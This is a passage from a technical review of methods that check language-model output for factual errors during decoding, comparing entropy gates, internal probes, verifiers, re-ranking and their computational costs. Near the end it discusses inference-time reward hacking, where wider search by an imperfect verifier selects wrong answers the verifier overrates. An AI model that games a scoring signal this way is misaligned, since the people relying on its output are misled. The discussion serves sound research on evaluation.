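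These errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. When Llama answered trivia questions under two prompts, 27% of the confident errors made under either prompt occurred under both, compared with 4% for randomly chosen sets of hallucinations of the same size.

The range of 10% to 40% applies to whole answers, under prompts chosen to cause mistakes, and only where the model knew the right answer. It therefore does not measure the share of errors that a gate would miss in ordinary summaries, and it leaves out cases in which a model has confidently learned something false. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, studied wrong answers with unusually high confidence, whatever their cause. They found that such answers were common in question answering and harder than other hallucinations to correct by further training or by asking the model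 to reflect.

Wrong answers usually have higher entropy than correct ones, but *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* found the reverse for questions about citations. The paper recommends looking citations up instead of relying on the model's confidence.

### What it takes to measure uncertainty

Computing entropy takes little work once the generator has produced its probabilities. It requires about five operations for each token in the vocabulary, or about 640,000 per step for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter generator uses about 16 billion operations per step, about 25,000 times as many.

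Access to the probabilities can be a bigger obstacle. Some commercial services return them only for the 20 most likely tokens, or not at all. Entropy calculated from 20 tokens is too low because it ignores the rest, but Evans and colleagues found that it still worked for deciding how much to branch. They simulated this restriction with an open model rather than testing a closed one.

Choosing a good threshold also requires labelled data. AdaDec could use existing reference programs, but a gate for fact-checking would need annotated factual errors, preferably from the same generator and the same kind of text.

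### Whether the verifier is right at uncertain steps

No study seems to have measured a faithfulness verifier's accuracy separately at uncertain and confident steps. The prefix verifier of Harary and colleagues is weakest early in a sentence. If the generator is often uncertain there, checking only at uncertain steps will often use the verifier where it is least reliable.

The verifier's mistakes also matter more when the generator is undecided. Under Harary and colleagues' penalty rule, a score just below 0.48 for "Jeremy" is enough to put "Nicky" ahead if "Nicky" gets no penalty. This helps if "Jeremy" is wrong, but an equally small mistake could replace a correct name.

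When the generator is very confident, the same rule cannot change its choice. If "Jeremy" has a probability of 0.95, top-p sampling leaves no other candidate, so a penalty cannot change which name the decoder writes. A gate can skip the check at those steps without missing any correction the rule would have made.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the decoder checks only the steps where the generator is uncertain, which are 20% of all steps. If 60% of errors begin at those steps and the verifier catches 70% of the errors it checks, the decoder catches 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of all errors, compared with 70% if it checks every step. It therefore keeps 60% of the benefit of checking every step and, based on the earlier example of checking one step in five, adds only 37% as many operations.

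The assumed coverage is realistic if summaries resemble the responses that Snel and Oh studied. With an AUROC of 0.8 and the same bell-curve assumption as before, other thresholds would give these results:

| Steps checked | Errors covered by the gate | Errors caught by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 23% |
| 10% | 46% | 32% |
| 20% | 64% | 45% |
| 40% | 83% | 58% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% |

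The calculation assumes that the verifier catches the same share of errors at uncertain steps as at other steps. If it caught 85% of the errors at uncertain steps and 47.5% of the others, checking every step would still catch 70% of all errors, but the 20% gate in the first example would catch 51%. If it caught 60% of the errors at uncertain steps and 85% of the others, checking every step would again catch 70%, but the gate would catch only 36%.

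The decoder could catch some of the missed errors by also checking names, dates and numbers, even when the generator is confident. If those checks covered half of the errors that the entropy gate misses, coverage would rise from 60% to 80% and the share of errors caught from 42% to 56%. To correct a confident error, the decoder would have to block the rejected word or consider less likely candidates, because its usual list of candidates may contain no alternative. The decoder would still miss confident errors in ordinary words, unless signals inside the generator reveal them.

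## Reading warning signs inside the generator

At each step, a generator computes many internal numbers in addition to its probabilities. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each of the 32 layers represents the latest token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called a *hidden state*, and passes it to the next layer. A *probe* is a small classifier or regressor that takes such internal numbers as input and predicts, for example, whether the generator has just made an error.

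A probe takes little computation because the generator already produces the probe's input. One of the probes described below has about 2.1 million parameters, while the prefix verifier of Harary and colleagues has nearly 600 times as many.

A probe saves computation, but it is not independent of the generator. An entailment model processes the article with its own weights, so it can identify "Nicky" as the right name even if the generator has confused him with someone else. A probe uses only the generator's representation of the article, which may contain the same confusion.

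### Attention to the source

One internal signal is how strongly the generator draws on the article while it writes. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measured this in each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer:

lookback ratio = A(article) / (A(article) + A(new text))

Suppose an attention head puts 60% of its attention on a 500-token article and 40% on the 20 tokens written so far. The average attention weight per token is 0.0012 for the article and 0.02 for the written tokens, so the ratio is 0.06. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model has 1,024 heads. A logistic regression combines their ratios, averaged over a short passage, into a probability that the passage is faithful. A high ratio indicates a faithful passage in some heads and an error in others.

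The classifier cannot choose between "Jeremy" and "Nicky" directly, because the attention weights at that step are the same whichever name comes next. The decoder therefore samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, keeps the one the classifier scores highest, and repeats. GPT-4o judged 49.0% of XSum summaries correct with greedy decoding and 58.6% with this method. Replacing the classifier with an entailment model trained on 731,000 examples gave 59.0%, but an entailment model trained on the same small dataset as the classifier gave only 44.1%.

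Probes on hidden states did not improve the summaries, although they had scored very well in testing. One trained on question answering scored an AUROC of 0.97 on new questions but 0.58 on summaries. The attention classifier scored 0.87 on questions and 0.66 on summaries. A probe can therefore learn features of one task that are of little use in another.

The classifier takes almost no time, but the generator writes eight times as much text as it keeps. Later methods avoid generating this extra text. *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing* changes the attention weights where a classifier predicts an error, and *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues) combines attention with uncertainty in a single pass.

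### Accepting or rejecting whole reasoning steps

Purohit, Narayanam and Pal (2026), in *From Tokens to Steps*, use attention to decide when a small draft model's work is good enough. Their system, SpecGuard, solves mathematics problems as follows:

1. The draft model writes 16 versions of the next reasoning step.
2. A separate small model compares their meanings, and the program picks the version most similar to the others.
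3. The program finds the lowest log probability of any token in that version. It also finds the lowest grounding score, which is the share of a token's attention that goes to the question and the steps accepted so far.
4. It rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1, and adds 0.3 times the probability score to 0.7 times the grounding score.
5. If the total is at least 0.7, the step stays. Otherwise a larger model writes 16 new versions, and the program picks one of them in the same way.

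A step with a probability score of 0.9 and a grounding score of 0.6 gets 0.69, so the system rejects it despite the model's confidence. The table shows the share of problems solved with draft and main models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters:

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model alone | 83.0% | 94.7% | 40.6% |
| Larger model, majority vote | 84.9% | 95.2% | 41.0% |
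| Speculative decoding with a separate verifier | 82.4% | 94.4% | 39.6% |
| SpecGuard without the attention score | 83.2% | 94.5% | 39.7% |
| SpecGuard | 85.4% | 95.8% | 41.2% |

The attention score added between 1.3 and 2.2 points over the probabilities alone. But SpecGuard beat the larger model's majority vote by at most 0.6 points on these three tests.

Purohit and colleagues report about 11% less running time than speculative decoding with a separate verifier. They did not compare running times with the larger model alone or with ordinary speculative decoding.

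In one published example, the separate verifier scored a step 0.96 even though the step added 175, 140 and 280 and got 535 instead of 595. SpecGuard reached the right answer to the same problem. However, all the tests were in mathematics, and a summary can be unfaithful even when the generator attends to the source. For example, a generator that wrongly writes "lost 1-0 to Charles" may well be attending to the article's mention of Charles.

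### Going back after a warning

*Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding* (DSVD; Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses hidden states to decide when to roll back. It attaches a small probe to every layer and averages the probes' outputs to get one probability of hallucination per token.

The training data doesn't require people to label individual tokens. The generator answers questions with known answers, and for each wrong response a program looks for the point where the correct answer would have been most likely. In "Fullers Bridge is located in New Zealand", that point is after "in", where "Australia" should have followed, so the program labels "New" as the start of the error.

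During generation, the decoder goes back ten tokens if the probability of hallucination exceeds 0.5 for any of the last ten. It then uses beam search to write five continuations of 20 tokens, and picks one by adding up this score over its tokens:

log P(token) − 0.1 · log P(hallucination)

The probe influences this choice only mildly. Raising a token's probability of hallucination from 1% to 50% lowers its score by 0.39 points, the same as making the token about a third less likely. Setting the penalty to zero lowered most results by less than a point.

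The decoder waits for several tokens because errors are easier to detect after they occur. In a separate test with the Vicuna-7B model, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an answer to a science question would be correct. Using hidden states from the answer instead of the question alone raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.87, and on two other datasets from 0.63 to 0.77 and from 0.68 to 0.76. Snel and Oh found the opposite pattern for entropy, whose signal was strongest on the first hallucinated token. A decoder could therefore use entropy before a word and a probe after it.

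The table compares greedy decoding with DSVD. The TruthfulQA score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. FActScore is the share of individual facts in generated biographies that a reference source supports:

| Generator | TruthfulQA | FActScore | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B | 31.9 → 48.4 | 32.6 → 33.3 | 59.8% → 61.8% |
| Llama-3, 8B | 49.7 → 52.3 | 35.9 → 37.7 | 65.1% → 66.4% |
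| Qwen2.5, 7B | 28.4 → 28.9 | 25.6 → 28.1 | 72.0% → 72.7% |

Apart from the large gain for Llama-2 on TruthfulQA, the improvements are small but consistent. The gains also depend on the probe. Most of them disappeared when, instead of using the probe, the decoder went back whenever the second most likely token was over 0.7 times as likely as the first. Llama-2's TruthfulQA score fell to 29.2, below its score with greedy decoding.

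When an 8-billion-parameter generator wrote long biographies, the probes added 5% to the time per token, and ten rollbacks raised the increase to 20%. In a 50-token answer, even one ten-token rollback would add about 20% to the number of steps.

A warning also doesn't supply the right answer. In one published example, the question was about Joaquín Eufrasio Guzmán's occupation. With greedy decoding, the generator described him as a Mexican-American artist. After the rollback, it described him as a Mexican politician who governed Sinaloa from 2011 to 2017. The occupation matches the reference answer, "politician", but Guzmán was a 19th-century politician in El Salvador.

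### Switching off the layers that recall facts

*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents DESCAPE, a method that aims to act before the generator writes an error. DESCAPE tests how much each candidate token depends on the layers that contribute most to recalling facts.

They found those layers using trivia questions that the generator had answered correctly. In seven neighbouring layers at a time, they set the output of the *multilayer perceptron* to zero and measured how far the log probability of the correct answer fell. The multilayer perceptron is the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and earlier research had linked it to stored facts. The drop was largest for layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and for layers 20 to 26 in Mistral.

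The signal for a candidate v is then

δ(v) = log P(v) − log P_off(v)

where P_off is the candidate's probability with those layers switched off. Computing it directly requires a second pass of the generator at every step. Ryu and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict δ from the hidden state at the last of these layers and the candidate's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the token. The training data came from up to 3,000 general questions. The labels were measured values of δ, so nobody had to mark which statements were true.

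During beam search, the decoder adjusts each candidate's log probability by the predicted signal:

- Above 3, it subtracts half of the excess.
- From 0.5 up to 3, it adds 0.3.
- Below 0.5, it changes nothing.

One published question asks which Northern European country has had the best results in PISA, an international school test, since 2015. Greedy decoding answers "Finland" and DESCAPE answers "Estonia", which is correct. With invented probabilities, the calculation could be:

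| Candidate | Probability | Probability with layers off | Signal | Log probability | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.50 | 0.005 | 4.61 | −0.69 | −0.80 | −1.50 |
| Estonia | 0.30 | 0.030 | 2.30 | −1.20 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| The | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.22 | −2.30 | 0 | −2.30 |

The researchers chose these layers because they support correct answers, yet they penalise a strong signal. They justify this by noting that, within wrong answers, hallucinated tokens had extreme values more often than the other tokens did. But the other tokens include words such as "the", for which the signal is near zero, so part of the difference may only reflect that errors tend to occur in names and numbers.

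The thresholds raise a similar doubt. For Llama, half of the positive predicted signals were above 3.11, so the standard setting penalises more than half of them. The researchers also tried thresholds calculated from unlabelled text, which gave a bonus to signals between 3.11 and 7.41 and a penalty only to those above 7.41. Many candidates that had been penalised now received a bonus, yet the TruthfulQA score fell by only 0.5 points. If the middle band identified true statements, moving it that far should have changed the score more.

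### What DESCAPE improves and how long it takes

The table compares greedy decoding with DESCAPE on generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The last two rows count only answers that match the reference exactly:

| Test | Llama-3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 47.1 → 67.2 | 47.0 → 47.9 | 40.7 → 40.8 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful × informative | 44.4 → 48.5 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 39.7 → 42.2 |
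| TriviaQA | 35.7% → 39.8% | 35.2% → 41.2% | 48.1% → 49.6% |
| Natural Questions | 10.1% → 1.8% | 0.3% → 0.5% | 11.1% → 8.0% |

Llama's 20-point gain on biographies is by far the largest, and the other two generators barely improved on that test. A pilot with 100 examples suggests that the signal explains only part of Llama's gain. Llama scored 57.8 with the penalty and bonus both off, and 61.6 with both on. The pilot used fewer examples than the main test, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, other features of the decoder, such as how it ranks texts of different lengths, may have contributed much of the improvement.

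Small pilots are also noisy. Two runs with identical settings scored 52.8 and 48.2 on TruthfulQA, compared with 43.6 without the signal. In the main test, Llama's gain on TruthfulQA came from more informative answers, while the share of truthful answers fell from 62.9% to 62.0%.

The poor result on Natural Questions is partly due to answer format. Llama's answers grew from 12 to 44 tokens on average, and a longer answer cannot exactly match a short reference. When any answer containing the reference counted as correct, greedy decoding scored 75.4% and DESCAPE scored 75.8%. In short answers, when the generator already ranked the right token first, the adjustments kept it first at least 97.9% of the time.

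The probe predicts the signal only roughly. On TruthfulQA with Llama, it recognised 69.6% of the candidates whose real signal was in the penalty range and 75.8% of those in the lowest range. Overall agreement was 56.3%, so agreement must have been even lower in the middle range, where candidates get the bonus. But replacing the probe with the real signal lowered Llama's TruthfulQA score from 48.5 to 46.7 and almost doubled the time per token. So the benefit does not seem to depend on measuring the signal accurately.

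DESCAPE took 27.5 milliseconds per token on TruthfulQA, 1.10 times as long as greedy decoding. The probe adds little to this time because, with five beams and 12 candidates per beam, it increases the generator's arithmetic by about 0.3%. Beam search with five beams normally takes longer than greedy decoding, and the ordinary version took 1.54 times as long.

The figure is low mainly because of *early stopping*, which ends the search once a finished text scores higher than every unfinished one. In the pilot, early stopping cut the time per token from 56.1 to 27.5 milliseconds on TruthfulQA and from 34.7 to 22.6 milliseconds on biographies. Without it, DESCAPE would probably take around twice as long as greedy decoding on TruthfulQA. Any beam search could use early stopping, so a fair speed comparison would also apply it to the competing methods.

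### Errors that resemble knowledge

The main objection to all these methods is that a probe can miss errors the generator learned in training. If the generator's weights encode a false association, its internal activity may look the same when it states that falsehood as when it recalls a fact.

Ryu and colleagues raise this objection against methods such as DSVD. They argue that their own signal differs because it comes from intermediate layers and is separate from the final output distribution. The formula only partly supports this. The signal can distinguish two candidates with the same probability, so it contains extra information, but it is the difference between two output log probabilities computed from the same weights. If those weights link the wrong country to a question, switching off some layers does not provide an independent check.

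Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. Llama-3-8B can use the link between Barack Obama and Chicago to write correctly that Obama studied there, or falsely that he was born there. To find errors of this kind, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person or thing named in the question and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed an error as driven by an association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

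Existing methods detected association-driven errors with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether its output is true. Association-driven errors made up 16% of all errors in their data, but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, which users probably ask about more often.

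Internal signals can still be useful, because many errors occur even though the model has the relevant knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which models had to choose between two candidates and also answered separate questions about the two facts that decided the choice. In 61% of its wrong choices, one version of Claude had answered both separate questions correctly. In such cases, the hidden states might contain evidence against the error. *D-Score* (2026) makes the same distinction between unsupported claims that a detector could in principle recognise from a model's internal state and those about which the model lacks the necessary information.

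Studies disagree about how much information the internal state adds to the output. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that token probabilities barely separated hallucinated responses from supported ones, with AUROCs of 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.51 on RAGTruth. On another benchmark, two kinds of probe averaged 0.88 across 12 models, but five other internal methods were close to chance. The probability result fits Snel and Oh's finding, because an average over a whole response would hide a warning in a single token.

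*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used a stronger output-based baseline, which combined the question, the answer, its probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. With Llama, adding hidden states raised AUROC by only 0.004 on a task where models recalled the codes of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions in the strictest comparison. The recall task left little room for improvement because errors could usually be detected from the code itself. But sampling repeated answers at every token takes too much computation during decoding, so a probe that captures much of the same information in one pass may still be useful.

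*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) identifies comparison with external evidence as the most direct way to detect false beliefs that a model repeats confidently and consistently. Guo and colleagues likewise suggest connecting DSVD to an external knowledge base, since their method depends on knowledge already in the generator.

A probe could act as a gate that triggers an entailment model, which would process the source independently and make the final judgement. But like an entropy gate, the probe could fail to trigger this check when the generator makes a confident error, such as claiming that Obama was born in Chicago.

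## Whether the extra computation is well spent

Checking facts during decoding usually produces more faithful text than ordinary decoding with the same generator. But that comparison is unfair, because the extra resources could instead be used to run a larger generator, or to generate several complete texts and choose the best. A fair comparison holds latency, memory or the number of operations equal. Latency matters most to a person waiting for an answer, memory to someone running a model on a laptop, and operations to the owner of a busy server.

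A method can add little delay but still generate many tokens in total. *Mid-Harness* (2026) compares ways of choosing among eight possible actions for a command-line AI agent. Scoring each action separately and ranking all eight together each added no more delay per run than writing 1,300 tokens would. But the verifier wrote about 7,000 tokens in total when it scored the actions separately, compared with only 600 when it ranked them together.

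### A larger generator

Harary and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter generator with their one-billion-parameter verifier matches the faithfulness and speed of an 8-billion-parameter generator while using half the memory. The table gives the share of supported sentences, GPT-4.1's rating from 1 to 5, and the time per summary:

| Dataset and system | Supported | GPT-4.1 rating | Seconds |
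|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, 3 billion with prefix check | 82.4% | 3.59 | 5.43 |
| XSum, 8 billion alone | 81.5% | 3.63 | 5.30 |
| CNN/DM, 3 billion with prefix check | 85.8% | 3.73 | 7.18 |
| CNN/DM, 8 billion alone | 87.9% | 3.87 | 6.76 |

On XSum the two systems are about equally faithful. Each scores higher on one of the two measures, and both differences are within the margin of error. On CNN/DM the larger generator is more faithful by both measures and slightly faster. The claim therefore holds for one of the two datasets.

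At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the smaller generator and its verifier take up about 8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 for the larger generator. But if the verifier scores six candidates per step, the pair needs more arithmetic, about 20.8 billion operations per token compared with 16 billion for the larger generator.

The verifier is harder to justify with the smallest generator. On XSum, the 3-billion-parameter model alone was faster and more faithful (76.2% in 3.10 seconds) than the 1-billion-parameter model with the verifier (74.8% in 4.84 seconds). The same was true on CNN/DM, so the only advantage of the smaller model with the verifier is that it uses somewhat less memory.

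With OLMo generators, the gap is much wider. The 1-billion-parameter model with the verifier reached 76.1% on XSum in 6.62 seconds, while the 7-billion-parameter model alone reached 85.2% in 7.43 seconds. On CNN/DM, the 7-billion-parameter model alone took 9% longer and again scored about nine points higher. A verifier is therefore best used with the largest generator that fits in memory. Among the Llama systems, the 8-billion-parameter generator with the verifier was the most faithful, but Harary and colleagues did not compare it with a larger model.

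### Choosing among finished texts

Re-ranking is a stronger alternative to lookahead. In the timing experiment by Wan and colleagues on XSum, greedy decoding took 0.39 seconds per summary, and DAE, the metric that flags unsupported grammatical relations, found errors in 65.4% of the summaries. Re-ranking ten summaries from a beam search took 0.77 seconds and reduced that share to 56.3%, while lookahead took 3.00 seconds and reduced it to 52.5%. Re-ranking achieved 70% of lookahead's improvement with 15% of the added time.

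That re-ranker used only BS-Fact, the similarity measure that also guides the lookahead. In the main experiments, a re-ranker that combined four metrics came within 1.5 points of lookahead on DAE, but Wan and colleagues give no running time for it. Human raters preferred lookahead, but the margin could be due to chance. In an equal-time test, the re-ranker could use the full three seconds on a larger pool of summaries. It might then match lookahead, since the best summary in the beam kept improving as the beam widened.

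*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a different kind of generator. A *diffusion language model* starts from a row of blank positions and fills in several at a time, in any order. In the paper's method, a verifier reads the unfinished text after each block of 32 tokens and gives a score predicting whether the final answer will be right. If the score is below 0.5, the generator writes four new versions of the block, and the decoder keeps the highest-scoring of the five. It does this at most three times per problem.

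The rival, best-of-4, writes four complete answers and uses the same verifier to pick one. The table averages the results over five tests. Computation is the number of passes relative to greedy decoding, including the verifier's:

| Generator | Greedy | Guided | Best-of-4 | Computation, guided | Computation, best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Base, fine-tuned | 35.3% | 43.4% | 44.9% | 2.7× | 3.9× |
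| LLaDA Instruct | 39.4% | 44.8% | 49.8% | 2.2× | 4.0× |
| Dream | 45.0% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 2.2× | 3.9× |

Best-of-4 was more accurate than guided decoding in 12 of the 15 combinations of generator and test, and at most one point behind in the other three. Oh and colleagues write that guided decoding comes close to best-of-4 with as little as 40% of the computation. That figure comes from LLaDA Instruct on school mathematics, where guidance raised accuracy from 79.2% to 83.0% and best-of-4 raised it to 87.6%. Guidance therefore achieved less than half of best-of-4's gain, though it gained more per added pass on average. Choosing between two complete answers would take about as much computation as guidance, so it would be a fairer comparison than choosing among four.

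These figures count passes and don't measure time. An idle processor can write the four complete answers in parallel because they are independent, while guided decoding must score a block before rewriting it. Someone waiting for a single answer might therefore get it sooner from best-of-4.

The experiment also shows that rewriting helps little without a good verifier. Oh and colleagues kept the rewriting procedure the same and changed only the score that controls it. On school mathematics, the fine-tuned LLaDA model solved 68.7% of problems with greedy decoding. With rewriting, it solved 72.2% when the score was the model's confidence, 67.9% when it was the model's evaluation of its own work, and 78.8% when it came from the trained verifier.

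All five tests use mathematics or programming problems, where a program can check the final answer. They do not test whether a text agrees with a source, and the results may differ for a summary with several independent facts. If each of four summaries contains a different error, best-of-4 cannot return a correct one, but a decoder that checks each sentence could still build one sentence by sentence.

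### When the judge resembles the verifier

Most of the gains in faithfulness were measured by automatic judges, which may miss the same errors as the verifier. Harary and colleagues measured the share of supported sentences with MiniCheck, an entailment model with 7 billion parameters. Their verifier is also an entailment model, and they chose its penalty threshold using MiniCheck's scores on separate articles. If both models accept the same kind of error, it can stay in the text without lowering the measured faithfulness.

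The best reply is that GPT-4.1, a different kind of judge, also rated the checked summaries higher for every Llama generator. It is not fully independent either, because GPT-4 marked or wrote many of the errors in the verifier's training data. The two judges also disagree about how much the verifier is worth. The next table expresses the gain from the verifier as a share of the gain from moving to the next larger Llama:

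| Generator with the verifier | XSum, MiniCheck | XSum, GPT-4.1 | CNN/DM, MiniCheck | CNN/DM, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, compared with 3 billion | 85% | 74% | 89% | 40% |
| 3 billion, compared with 8 billion | 117% | 86% | 73% | 26% |

In all four comparisons, the verifier helps less when GPT-4.1 rates the text than when MiniCheck does. One possible reason is that MiniCheck overrates text that a similar model helped choose. Another is that GPT-4.1's ratings also reflect how serious an error is, while MiniCheck only accepts or rejects each sentence. Some of the rating differences are small, so the percentages are rough.

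Neither kind of judge is fully reliable. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) appended a random sentence from the source to summaries with known errors, leaving the errors in place. This raised most metrics' scores by about as much as having a person correct the error, or by more. A smaller version of MiniCheck was among the metrics tested. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini resisted this trick, but its ratings depended partly on what the model had learned in training. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

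Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, made correct answers worse in four stages. In one example, they moved the adoption of the US Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and then to 1781. Methods that split an answer into separate claims tracked the decline in accuracy better than language models that judged the whole answer. A judge can therefore ignore harmless changes, as Ramprasad and Wallace found, and still be poor at measuring how many errors a text contains.

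The share of supported sentences also depends on how a summary divides its claims into sentences. If one of three sentences is false, the summary scores 67%, and adding a true sentence raises the score to 75% without removing the error. In the published example about the footballer Pidgeley, the ordinary summary puts three claims into one sentence, so one false claim reduces its score to zero. The checked summary has three sentences and would still score 67% if the judge rejected one of them. Counting unsupported claims per summary would reduce this problem.

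### Copied text and unreliable references

A decoder can also raise its faithfulness score by copying the source. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) rewrites sentences from fact-checking articles so that they make sense on their own. A sentence that was hardly changed could still get a high entailment score, so the paper's measure penalizes shared wording.

Wan and colleagues have the best reply to this worry, because they measured copying. With lookahead, the share of faithful summaries rose by 30%, while MINT, their measure of rewording, fell by only 7%. These percentages come from different scales, so the gain is not simply four times the loss. Still, such a small change in wording makes it unlikely that copying explains most of the improvement. Wan and colleagues also added rewording to the lookahead score:

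h = 0.75 · BS-Fact + 0.25 · MINT

This reduced copying but made the text slightly less faithful. The same term could be added to other verifiers' scores, though it would be harder to apply to an unfinished sentence.

Comparisons with reference summaries have a different weakness, because the references can include details that aren't in the article. One XSum article reports that two men went to hospital after an attack on the Linn Road. Its reference summary adds from outside the article that the attack happened in Larne and that a gang used baseball bats and a hatchet. A faithful summary loses points for omitting these details. Lookahead lowered ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with references, from 37.1 to 35.3 on XSum and from 30.0 to 28.7 on CNN/DM, yet human raters found its summaries the most informative on both datasets. A small fall in overlap, or no fall at all, is therefore weak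 evidence about whether the summaries got worse.

### Searching too hard for a high score

Even a good verifier makes some mistakes, and a wider search is more likely to find them. Suppose that 30% of a generator's summaries are faithful and 69% contain errors that the verifier recognises. The remaining 1% contain errors that the verifier wrongly scores above everything else. If the decoder picks the highest-scoring of N summaries, the chance that it returns a faithful one is

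0.99^N − 0.69^N

The chance that the verifier picks a correct summary is 30% with one summary to choose from, 79% with five and 88% with ten, but only 37% with a hundred. A pool that large usually contains one of the rare incorrect summaries that the verifier scores above correct ones.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same pattern on school mathematics, where accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidate answers grew. It counters the decline by lowering the scores of answers that look unlike the generator's typical ones, because the verifier is less reliable on them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, as selection by an imperfect score gets stronger, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable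 Problems* (2026) found the decline on some datasets but not others.

Checking during generation also carries the risk that an early mistake by the verifier will remove every correct option. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that guided search beat repeated sampling when both used few candidates, but did worse when both used many, because it sometimes discarded all the valid solutions.

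In summarisation, ranking even ten candidates by a weak metric can raise the metric's score without making the summaries more accurate. When Wan and colleagues ranked XSum summaries by FactCC, a trained classifier of factual errors, the FactCC score rose from 23.0 to 41.9, but the share of summaries that DAE flagged for errors stayed at 63.5%. Ranking by BS-Fact lowered that share to 56.3%. They also describe an earlier study in which re-ranking with entailment models increased the number of unfaithful summaries. Their combination of four metrics offers partial protection, because an inaccurate summary is less likely to score well on all four.

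The prefix check also has some protection, because it chooses only among tokens to which the generator gives high probability, and it penalises poorly supported ones without rewarding the rest. But its choices accumulate over a summary. Ten choices between two words can produce 1,024 different texts, so the search can be large even with few candidates per step.

### Running times depend on the program

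Published speeds depend on the software used as well as the method. In tests by Harary and colleagues, context-aware decoding took 13.3 seconds per XSum summary, although its two passes per token should take only about 3.5 seconds. They ran their own verifier with vLLM, a program designed to process many requests efficiently, and the prefix check took 4.84 seconds.

An efficient version of context-aware decoding would therefore probably be faster than the prefix check, although the version Harary and colleagues tested was 2.7 times slower. Judging by their tests, the efficient version would still be less faithful.

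The prefix check's speed advantage over lookahead is more secure. If the lookahead program was as inefficient as the one for context-aware decoding, a more efficient version would take about 30 seconds per summary on either dataset, five to six times as long as the prefix check. The reported average was 25.8 times as long. DESCAPE's speed also depended on early stopping. A fair test would use the same software, beam width and stopping rule for every method.

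### Many users on one server

A single user's waiting time shows little about how many people a server can handle. Suppose a processor can read 200 tokens in one pass before the pass becomes noticeably slower. With greedy decoding, 200 users can share each pass, at one token each. A prefix check with three partial summaries and six candidates for each sends the verifier 18 tokens per user, so 11 users fill a pass. Lookahead also fills its passes with 11 users if it completes all 18 candidates, but it needs up to 1,275 generator passes for a 50-token summary instead of 50.

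Once the passes are full, the number of operations largely determines how many users a server can handle. This favours the 8-billion-parameter generator alone over the 3-billion-parameter generator with a verifier. But the pair's weights take up less memory, which leaves more for each user's key-value cache, and that could matter more when the documents are long. Only a test under load could show which effect is larger.

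Speculative decoding has the same problem because it also relies on spare processing capacity. *Seeing What Matters, Verifying What Pays* (2026) presents a version for vision-language models that adapts to the server's load. When the server handled only one request at a time, simple drafting made one model 2.1 to 4.6 times as fast, depending on the task, but such a speed-up can shrink when other users need the same capacity. For fact-checking, a server could check fewer steps as its load rises, but users would then get less reliable text at busy times unless the gate kept the most useful checks.

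### Who can use these methods

Changing the next token requires access to the generator's logits, and most probes need its internal activations. Anyone who runs an open model has both, as does a company that runs a closed model, but the company's customers often do not. The draft-model method of Nakshatri and colleagues also needs a small and a large model with the same vocabulary, and they note that closed model families with suitable sizes are hard to find.

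Customers without this access can still choose among several finished responses or check a single finished one. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a system that calls a language model once to split a response into claims, then uses a small entailment model to compare each claim with passages from the source. The language model reads only the response, not the long source document, and the entailment model has about 5% as many parameters. The system needs no logits from the generator, but correcting or replacing a response that fails the check takes more computation.

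Nakshatri and colleagues tested generators of up to 13 billion parameters because their computing resources were limited, and they expect their method to work with larger ones. Part of the case for using it with larger open models is that the verifier would add relatively little computation. For a 70-billion-parameter generator, scoring six candidates per step with the one-billion-parameter prefix verifier would add only about 11% to the number of operations.

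Whether that 11% would be well spent depends on the verifier's accuracy. A larger generator makes fewer errors, and those that remain may be harder for a small verifier to recognise. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gained 2.3 to 2.4 points from the prefix check, while the one-billion-parameter version gained 6.5 to 7.8. With the verifier trained only on complete texts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama became less faithful on XSum. The prefix verifier was trained only on English text. Its summarisation tests used only news, so a company would need to test it on medical or legal documents before using it to check them.
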